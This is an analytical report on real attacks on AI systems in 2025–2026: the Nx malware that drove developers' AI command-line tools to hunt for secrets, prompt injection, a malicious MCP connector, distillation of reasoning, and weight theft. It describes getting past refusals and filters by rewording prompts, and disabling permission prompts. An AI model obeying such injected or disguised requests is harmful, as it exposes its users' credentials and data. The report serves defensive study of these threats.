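Nx is a free tool for building and testing JavaScript programs. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week and calls the attack one of the first supply-chain attacks to abuse the AI tools on developers' machines. The attack may have exposed thousands of developers in just over five hours (Harel, 2025, *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*).

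The malware checked the developer's computer for command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Q, which can read files there. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. Later, the attackers used developers' GitHub accounts to make private code public.

McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four different requests, which the attackers had published over about two hours. When he tried them on a test computer, Gemini carried out the first request every time and Claude always refused. The attackers then reworded the request to disguise its purpose, and Claude complied with the second version. The third version failed every time with Gemini and worked in two out of ten runs with Claude.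 McCarty concluded that the attackers had not tested their requests beforehand and were experimenting on their victims.

With only ten runs, two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. McCarty also used only one Mac, and he published his results three weeks after the attack, by which time the providers could have changed their tools.

Even when the AI complied, it did not always find much of value. In one test Claude listed 181,071 files, but the search included licences and instruction files, so most probably held no secrets. An ordinary program can search for files by name and doesn't refuse, but the attackers may have hoped that security software, which usually looks for suspicious code, would overlook a request written in plain English.

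The attackers could support three AI tools with very little extra work because all three accept requests in ordinary language. They depended on the popularity of Nx but could use whichever of the three the developer preferred.

### CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

In February 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The figure almost certainly comes from the Nx attack, not from 90 separate attacks like the one the EchoLeak researchers demonstrated.

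The main text of CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes how the Nx malware used victims' own AI tools to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. The executive summary uses nearly the same words about credentials and cryptocurrency when it reports that attackers injected prompts at 90 organisations. CrowdStrike does not explicitly connect the two figures, but they probably refer to the same attacks.

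If the figures do match, they count customers with infected computers. The malware was already running on those computers before it contacted an AI tool, so the attackers did not get in through prompt injection. Some of the customers may not have had any of the three AI tools, and McCarty's tests suggest that the tools often failed to carry out the malware's instructions. An AI tool could therefore have helped the thieves at well below 90 of CrowdStrike's customers. But CrowdStrike counted only its own customers, and the attack reached many other developers.

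The dispute is partly about the meaning of "prompt injection". The Nx malware gave its requests directly to the AI tools, so CrowdStrike can fairly use the term. But it then covers both an infected laptop and an assistant that an outsider can misdirect with an email. A company can deal with the first by keeping malware off its computers, but it can't deal with the second by blocking email, because its staff need to receive it.

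### What criminals have tried

Criminals have started to experiment with hidden instructions. The *Global Threat Report* mentions a phishing email containing hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious mail and help the email get through. CrowdStrike judged that such techniques had "not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale". The company sells protection against prompt injection, so it had little reason to understate the threat.

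In the introduction to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, CrowdStrike gives several examples of attacks on AI but attributes none of them to hidden instructions in an email or web page. Criminals stole access to companies' models, exploited flaws in AI server software, and used AI development environments to get into cryptocurrency companies. Sophos also found limited evidence of entirely new types of attack, though it warned that this could change as AI improves.

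Malicious add-ons are better documented. In the third quarter of 2025, somebody published postmark-mcp, an imitation of a real connector from the email service Postmark that lets AI agents send email. The fake also sent email through Postmark, but it forwarded users' emails to the attacker. It appeared to work normally and gave neither the user nor the model any sign of the forwarding. CrowdStrike did not say how many people had used it.

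Whoever controls a connector can copy all the data that passes through it, so the attacker did not need to write misleading instructions for a model. Because postmark-mcp followed the MCP standard, one version could work with several assistants.

Criminals have also spread Skrawl, a program that steals information from Macs, through fake extensions for the AI agent OpenClaw and through counterfeit download sites, according to SME Channels' *CrowdStrike Report Warns AI Race Is Fueling a New Wave*. Fake extensions are good bait because people who use agents are accustomed to installing extensions and giving them broad permissions.

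CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* describes other malware, called SANDWORM_MODE, that targeted all six parts of a typical AI development set-up. It ran as soon as a developer's program loaded the infected package. Its first stage only unpacked the rest, which made the malware hard for scanners to recognise.

Agents could make malicious packages spread faster. Sophos is concerned that coding agents may download one, or use a malicious connector, without anyone reviewing the choice. An agent told to fix a program may fetch the newest version of a package immediately, so companies that wait a day before installing updates need to apply that rule to agents too.

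### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters that look for them. Both make attacks harder, but neither stops every attack, because an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's filter by rewording their email.

A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker. Suppose that a model and its filters stop 99% of injected instructions. If an attacker sends 100 emails and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

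1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist another like it. That lowers the attacker's chances against a single company. But for the same reason, wording that works once may work against many other companies that use the same assistant, until the provider fixes the problem.

The alternative is to assume that someone will eventually mislead the assistant and to limit what it can do when that happens. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents, restricting what an assistant can open based on where a request came from, and controlling where its answers can send data. These measures are strongest when ordinary software enforces them. If a developer only labels an email as untrusted and tells the model to ignore commands in it, the defence still depends on the model following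 that instruction.

Strict separation makes an assistant safer but less useful. Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations. An insurer could hardly use this option for claims, because the assistant's main job is to read letters from outsiders. Instead, the insurer could have one model read each letter without access to anything else and pass only a claim number and a date to the assistant that opens customer files. A malicious letter could then cause that assistant to open the wrong file, but could not give it new instructions.

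No single precaution would have worked in all three of the 2025 cases:

| Precaution | EchoLeak | Salesloft Drift | Nx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for malicious instructions | Failed, because the researchers reworded the email | No help | Some requests failed, but rewording got others through |
| Separating outside text from private files | Would have stopped it | No help | No help, because the malware was already on the computer |
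| Restricting where answers can send data | Would have stopped it if no approved service could pass the data on | No help | Little help, because the malware could send data itself |
| Giving the assistant or connector less access | A smaller leak | A smaller theft | Little help unless it also restricted the malware |
| Asking a person to approve risky actions | Little help, because Copilot only answered a question | No help | The malware switched the questions off |

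Limiting access is the most dependable of these for a company that buys its assistant from someone else, because the company doesn't need to know how an attack will work. For example, a chat product that records sales leads does not need to read old support requests, and a Drift token without that permission would have been much less useful to the thieves. But somebody has to decide what access each assistant needs and review that decision whenever the assistant's job changes.

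Companies also have to detect the attacks that get through, which is difficult when an assistant misuses permissions it is supposed to have. CrowdStrike's threat hunters now see AI agents trigger possible warning signs at 2.5 times the rate people do. Most of that activity may be harmless, but it makes a hijacked agent's actions harder to pick out.

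## Copying models through their public interfaces

A competitor can copy some of an AI model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. This doesn't require hijacking an assistant or breaking into a server. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that others were distilling their models, and Anthropic attributed more than 150 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

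### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to write programs as well as Anthropic's Claude does. It first chooses perhaps 100,000 programming problems of varying difficulty. It then sends each problem to Claude, saves the answers and discards any programs that don't run. Finally, it trains its own model, called the student, on the problems and the remaining answers. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to answer as Claude, the teacher, did.

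A developer can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts at a task, then use training to reward the attempts that earned high grades.

Answers are most useful for copying a model when they include the reasoning it writes out before replying. A student model trained only on the final answers to maths problems learns little about how to reach them. Providers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and people trying to copy a model put much of their effort into making it reveal the full version.

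Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour on the tasks the developer chooses, but not its weights, which stay on the provider's servers. The student can have a different size and design, and may still be poor at tasks the developer left out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines a model for specific tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, still requires a great deal of computing power.

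### Permission, contracts and fraud

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google offers its cloud customers distillation tools. Distilling another company's model without permission usually breaks a contract. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally forbids customers from using the company's outputs to build competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

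It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation is legally theft. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit, and that American companies had therefore lobbied instead of filing civil suits. Gaining access with a stolen card or API key is fraud, whatever the user does with the answers. Anthropic says the campaigns against it relied on proxy services that used both stolen cards and stolen keys, so these campaigns overlap with the trade in stolen accounts.

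### The accusations of February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it write out its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name the sender, but attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

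In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so the provider has to detect connections between accounts.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It had compared internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

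OpenAI made its own accusation the same month in a memo to a US House committee. It said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and had developed new ways to disguise its requests, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

### Larger campaigns, and other people's data

In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers:

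| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May–July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July | Reasoning, coding, use of tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, use of tools |
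| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding, judging answers |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought transcripts from resellers | Not specified |

The totals suggest growth but can't measure it, because Anthropic gave no dates for the February figures and may have become better at detecting campaigns. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used Claude partly to clean up and grade material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

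Anthropic's findings cast doubt on Google's earlier statement that extraction does not normally put ordinary users at risk. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, shown customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It said that DeepSeek had done much the same, and that some of the requests DeepSeek forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed these customers' data to a foreign company the customers had not chosen.

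### Denials and government action

Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to changes in the model's design. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard. In February, Fortune (2026) had made a related comparison between Anthropic's complaint and the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

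The US government has mostly supported the companies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and the models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies recommended better detection, changes to how models respond to suspicious requests, and more intelligence sharing between companies.

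Penalties have come more slowly. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. This could limit how well they use copied material, but it does not ban the copying. No court is known to have ruled on any of the accusations.

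### How strong is the evidence?

Outsiders cannot check most of these accusations because the accusers hold the account records and have not published them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it cited the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls it already supported. The joint advisory makes the accusations somewhat more credible, but the public cannot tell how much of it is based on the agencies' own intelligence and how much on what the AI companies told them.

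Legitimate customers also send many similar requests, so volume alone is weak evidence of copying. An insurer that summarises 50,000 claims sends the same instructions 50,000 times, and a company choosing a model may put thousands of test questions to each candidate. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February could almost have been a large testing programme. Anthropic acknowledges that a single prompt from a campaign may look harmless. Its stronger evidence is the coordinated timing across accounts, the shared payment methods and the requests for hidden reasoning, which an insurer would have no reason to make.

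The Stack reported that researchers from seven institutions had found signs that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models. In July, hours after Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot.

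Several Chinese developers therefore probably collected answers from American models on a large scale. It is far less certain how much those answers improved any particular product. Similar outputs are not enough to show this, since two models may resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages. Later reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came from anonymous sources and remain unverified, as IBTimes UK noted.

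### How much a rival gains

Open experiments show that distillation can help a great deal on some tasks. In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own, much larger R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without examples from R1, it solved 47%. R1 itself solved 79.8%, so the distilled model came close to it in this one subject.

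Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues raised a similar student's score on the same competition from 26.7% to 50% using 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model. The competition had only 30 problems, so the gain was seven more correct answers.

Distillation is also cheap at this scale. Assuming each answer costs ten cents, 800,000 answers would cost $80,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million at the same price, or less if a reseller of stolen access offered a discount.

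These experiments probably overstate what a leading Chinese developer gains, because the student models started far behind their teachers and because answers to maths problems are easy to check. An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but closed little of the gap on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Kratsios similarly wrote that distilled products might appear comparable on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. Anthropic, by contrast, says its own research found that gains in reasoning carry over to other subjects, including dangerous ones such as biology, but it has not published the measurements.

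Better safeguards against distillation partly delayed Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Zhipu had been relying on copied answers to some extent. It still released another model, GLM-5.4, the same month.

Safeguards also influence which model a company copies. Anthropic said that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because their safeguards were weaker. In October Anthropic claimed that new defences had cut the extraction of reasoning by 90–99%, but admitted they could block a small number of legitimate requests, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. As in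 O'Donnell's model, better protection on one product makes the next one a more attractive target. But market share matters little, because copiers look for the best abilities rather than the most users.

### Stealing the weights

Unlike distillation, copying a model's weights also captures abilities that nobody thought to ask about. The thief could run the model privately, without usage limits or a provider watching for misuse, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. But stealing the weights normally requires a break-in or help from an employee, while distillation needs only an account.

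Model files are large, which helps defenders. GLM-5.5 reportedly has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fill 3 terabytes, and a thief sending out 100 megabytes a second would need a little over eight hours to copy it. If the company limited outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take almost five weeks.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop:

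| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

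RAND's researchers thought that companies could not reach SL5 without help from governments. Companies have claimed less than this. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or determined states. It also limited how fast data could leave its servers.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Google said that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. The best-known leak involved Meta's first LLaMA model, which somebody posted online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency would keep a theft secret and a company might not notice or disclose it.

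In the best-documented insider case, the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets. The case involved two Chinese companies. Over about a year, Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, which would help a competitor train its own models but would not give it Gemini. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Google's defences against outsiders did not stop him because he already had permission to open the files.

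## What the cases share, and where attackers are likely to turn next

Most of the attackers in the seven cases exploited weaknesses that have little to do with how models work. Linwei Ding, for example, took Google's AI secrets without needing a flaw in the AI itself.

| Part of the system | Way in | What they took | Who did it | Confirmed harm | Weakness specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
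| Paid model access (LLMjacking) | Stolen cloud credentials and API keys | Model use, for resale | Criminals | Charges of up to $1 million at some companies | No |
| Servers (Ray) | No password check | Computing time, credentials | Criminals | Hundreds of compromised clusters, many used for mining | No |
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | Stolen publishing token in March, uncancelled key in October | Credentials | TeamPCP in March, unknown in October | Stolen files linked to about 2,500 corporate domains; intruders in a few cloud accounts | No |
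| Model hub (Hugging Face) | Fake OpenAI release; malicious dataset | Passwords; five datasets and some service credentials | Criminals; OpenAI's test agents | Break-in confirmed; no count of computers infected by the fake release | Mostly not |
| Training data | Pages planted on the web | Nothing known | A pro-Russian network, suspected | None | Yes |
| Assistants | Stolen tokens (Drift), tampered package (Nx), hidden instructions (EchoLeak) | Customer records, private code | Criminals; researchers in the case of EchoLeak | Thefts from Drift's customers and Nx users; none from EchoLeak | Only in EchoLeak |
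| The model's abilities (distillation) | Fraudulent accounts | Answers and reasoning | Chinese developers, according to US companies and agencies | Copying on a large scale is probable; losses unknown | Yes |

### Ordinary weaknesses and confirmed damage

Apart from distillation, every confirmed theft in the table began with a stolen credential, a server that required no password, or a malicious file or package. Attackers use credentials to get in and steal more once inside, so one attack can enable the next. The October LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen keys for model access within hours.

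The comparison is somewhat biased toward ordinary attacks because they are easier to notice. LLMjacking produces a bill and mining slows a server down, but a model with a backdoor can behave normally for years. The table therefore covers only confirmed damage, and total damage could look different.

Distillation is the hardest case to rank by damage, because nobody has estimated the loss in a way outsiders can check. Someone who thinks American developers lost a lead worth billions through distillation would conclude that an AI-specific weakness did the most damage.

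Survey data from outside the seven cases mostly agrees with the table. IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Together these account for 54% of the breaches, or less if some organisations named both. The first category may include some AI-specific attacks, since a malicious connector for an assistant could count as a compromised plug-in.

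According to Joos (2026), whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model made almost no difference, as one would expect if most intruders got in through the software around the model. Joos also reports that 92% of the affected companies had inadequate access controls for their AI. This figure proves little without a comparison group. If 90% of the companies with no AI breach also had inadequate controls, the controls would have made hardly any difference.

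### How common are attacks on AI?

There is no general count of attacks on AI systems. The closest substitutes are the techniques CrowdStrike records, the incidents IBM's X-Force observes, IBM's breach survey, and the incidents collected by ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes judgements instead of counts.

| Source | Sample | What it measures | Interest | Comparable over time? |
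|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report | Mainly its own customers, July 2025 to June 2026 | Intrusions, and techniques that use or target AI | Sells protection | Poorly, because it widened its definition of an intrusion |
| IBM's X-Force index | Incidents X-Force observed in 2025 | How attacks began; chatbot logins for sale | Sells security services | No count of attacks on AI to compare |
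| IBM's breach survey | 602 organisations that had a breach | Breaches targeting AI models or applications, as the organisations reported them | Sells security services | Only two years, with caution |
| ENISA's threat landscape | 8,257 incidents affecting the EU in 2025, mainly from public sources | Cyber incidents of all kinds | Public agency | No, because the last two editions overlap |
| NCSC's assessment to 2027 | None | Analysts' estimates of likelihood | Public agency | No counts |

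CrowdStrike reported that "AI Model Access" made up 16% of the AI-related techniques it observed. It classified attackers' actions using ATLAS, a catalogue of AI-related techniques that the research organisation MITRE maintains. The 16% is a share of those actions, not of attacks, and one intruder may use several techniques. CrowdStrike did not publish the total, so the figure does not show how many actions involved model access.

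CrowdStrike's tally also includes attackers who use AI but don't attack it. They most often had a model write commands or malicious code, and the victims of such attacks may have no AI at all. Even the 16% covers different kinds of attack. In one of CrowdStrike's two examples of attacks on AI server software, the intruder only mined cryptocurrency. Techniques that disrupt AI systems or run up their costs made up another 8%.

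The total number of intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) points out that earlier editions of CrowdStrike's report counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while this one also counts automated attacks. If CrowdStrike did not recount the earlier year the new way, intrusions of the older kind may have fallen. CrowdStrike may be right to think that attackers are putting more effort into fewer, more complex campaigns, but the total would look the same if they had simply become less active.

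CrowdStrike also reported a 171% rise in financially motivated attacks on cloud accounts. These attacks include crypto-mining and ordinary credential theft as well as LLMjacking, so without a breakdown it is unclear how much LLMjacking grew.

IBM's survey comes closer to answering the question, because it asked organisations directly about breaches of AI. But the 20% is a share only of organisations that had already suffered some kind of breach, so it doesn't measure how many companies in general have had their AI attacked. That is a little over 120 organisations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that they came from 16 countries and 17 industries.

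A year earlier the figure was 13%, according to IBM (2025), which asked about AI security for the first time. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of seven points. But another 8% of organisations in the first survey did not know whether their AI had been breached. If all of them had been, the earlier figure would have been 21% and there would have been no increase. More companies also use AI now, so more of them have AI systems that can be breached.

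IBM's announcement leads instead with the finding that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". Most of these involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI's help, so the figure counts attacks that use AI and doesn't measure how often attackers target it.

IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) is more useful on how attackers get in. Exploited software flaws were the leading cause of the incidents X-Force observed, at 40%. Attacks that began with a publicly reachable application rose by 44%, which IBM attributes largely to missing authentication and to AI that helps attackers find flaws. Attackers could exploit 56% of newly disclosed flaws without logging in. Ray and Langflow fit this description, but so does much software unrelated to AI. The index's main figure for AI platforms, the 300,000 chatbot logins for sale, measures exposure.

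ENISA has nothing to sell, but its count is even less specific. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, accounted for 51.3% of the incidents and unauthorised access for 39.5%. A break-in at an AI server would normally be counted as unauthorised access, like any other break-in.

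The previous edition covered 4,875 incidents, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. The new total is 69% higher, but both editions include the first half of 2025, so the increase does not represent a year's growth. The new total also depends on what attackers and journalists choose to publicise, because ENISA relies mainly on public sources.

ENISA says that attackers increasingly treat AI as both a tool and a target. But in 2025 it saw them using AI "often in a supporting role", according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*. The NCSC's main judgements are also about attacks that use AI. It says these attacks will "almost certainly" become more effective and frequent.

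The NCSC's greatest worry about attacks on AI is prompt injection. According to ADS Group's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns that, if people treat the problem as one they can simply fix, data breaches could exceed those caused in the 2010s by SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases. The NCSC does not claim that prompt injection has already caused losses on that scale.

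### Criminals and resale prices

The number of attacks is a poor guide to the harm they do. Ideological incidents made up 57.3% of those ENISA counted, financially motivated ones 29.2% and espionage 6.3%, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. But the ideological incidents did little damage, and ENISA considers financially motivated crime the most serious short-term threat.

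Attackers with different motives also choose different AI targets. In the earlier formula, return = share × chance of success × value − cost, a target's value depends on what the attacker wants from it.

Criminals want something they can sell. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google found stolen model access on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Suppose a thief spends $500 on getting a key and finding customers, and resells 200 million tokens before the owner revokes the key. She takes in $5,000 at the highest price and $20 at the lowest, and needs to charge $2.50 per million tokens to break even.

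Thieves therefore have reason to prefer accounts with access to the most expensive models. Resellers have to charge less than the legitimate price, so a provider that cut its prices would hurt thieves much as a security measure would. Faster detection has a similar effect, since a thief whose key was revoked after 100 million tokens would need to earn $5 per million to break even. Criminals could still use a stolen cloud account for mining or extortion, so lower model prices would affect what they do with the account more than whether they steal it.

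Better protection of ordinary keys should push criminals towards gateways, a shift that has already begun. IT-Administrator describes a case in which an attacker used a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway to turn keys with limited permissions into full administrator access.

A provider's market share matters little to resellers, but judging by EchoLeak, it matters a good deal to anyone who has to get past a particular assistant's safeguards. If one assistant dominated office work, prompt injection would therefore probably become more attractive to criminals.

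Competition may also push some criminals towards attacking AI. IBM counted 49% more active ransomware and extortion groups in 2025 but only about 12% more publicly disclosed victims. The average group had about a quarter fewer disclosed victims, which gives some groups a reason to look for other income. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because a few people can operate under several group names.

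### States and particular targets

A state that wants know-how looks for the most capable model or the best chip design, and few organisations have either. If providers make distillation harder, recruiting an insider or stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, even though both cost more. If freely available models catch up with the leading ones, all these methods lose value.

Spies who want information care about what their target uses. An assistant with 5% of the world market would be worth months of work if it were standard in one country's foreign ministry. Spies already target cloud accounts, and CrowdStrike reported that state-linked intrusions into cloud systems rose by 266% in 2025, though it did not say how many involved AI.

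North Korean groups often behave like criminals. In January and February 2026, a group that CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies by publishing software projects that looked genuine but ran hidden commands when a developer opened them in an AI coding environment. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google attributes a similar method to a North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which altered the settings of the coding assistant Claude Code so that starting it downloaded malware. In both campaigns the AI tool was only a way in, so these groups would presumably switch to whatever tool cryptocurrency developers adopted next.

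### Influence operators and their audience

A propagandist wants to change the answers chatbots give to as many people as possible, so a chatbot's market share should matter more to a propagandist than to a key thief or a spy. But chatbots from different companies search much of the same web, so one set of pages can reach several of them. A propagandist has reason to tailor pages to one chatbot's search system only if that chatbot answers a large share of the public's questions.

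Manipulating search results also gives much quicker feedback than poisoning training data. An operator can publish a page, ask the chatbot a question a few days later and change the wording if the answer doesn't reflect the page. If providers exclude the known propaganda sites, operators will probably move to new addresses or post on reputable sites, since that is easier than attacking the training process.

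### When exploits become cheaper

AI can also reduce the work an attacker has to do. In November 2026 Google reported finding a program called exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it without human help.

Tools like this could make less common products worth attacking, as the Hugging Face break-in suggested. But this program's operator concentrated on popular web applications, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Even an attacker who can write ten exploits a day earns more by targeting the products with the most potential victims. Making exploits easier to write would therefore extend attacks to smaller products without making the large ones any safer.

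So far attackers have gained most from flaws that developers have already fixed. Known vulnerabilities and exploits both almost doubled between January and August 2026, according to IT-Administrator. Attacks on flaws that had no fix yet rose more slowly, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, although there were 22 in August. CrowdStrike found that when researchers had published demonstration code for a flaw, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 happened within 48 hours of the code's release.

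AI software that companies install themselves, such as Ray and LiteLLM, is particularly vulnerable because attackers can study a public fix while users are still upgrading. As exploits become easier to develop, such software should attract more attacks relative to hosted assistants.

### Forecasts for 2027

Manky (2026) summarises the security company Fortinet's 2027 forecast in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*. He expects attackers to target AI agents for their legitimate permissions, even when the software has no conventional flaw. In its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland, also regards agents with extensive permissions as an emerging risk. Manky adds that AI access has resale value, but warns that what criminals advertise does not always work.

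Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over crypto-mining, automate their search for exposed keys and exploit flaws in gateways, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Post Today (2026), a Thai news site, reports that Google also expects attacks to become more autonomous and better hidden in 2027. Current automated attack tools are fast but easy to spot.

These forecasts mostly agree with what the formula suggests, except that Manky emphasizes hijacked agents more. The seven cases don't rule that out, because companies are still giving agents access to their most valuable systems. But as long as a stolen token opens the same records, a criminal has little reason to spend weeks learning how to mislead an agent.

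| Expectation for 2027 | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers hijack agents to use their permissions | Manky | Agents gain much wider access, but investigators still find no major theft through a hijacked one |
| Stolen credentials, open servers and tampered packages remain the main ways in | The seven cases and IBM's survey | Hidden instructions cause more confirmed thefts than these three together |
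| Criminals automate the search for keys and attack more gateways | Google, in Infosecurity Magazine | Decoys record no more searches for keys, and investigators find no new attacks on gateways |
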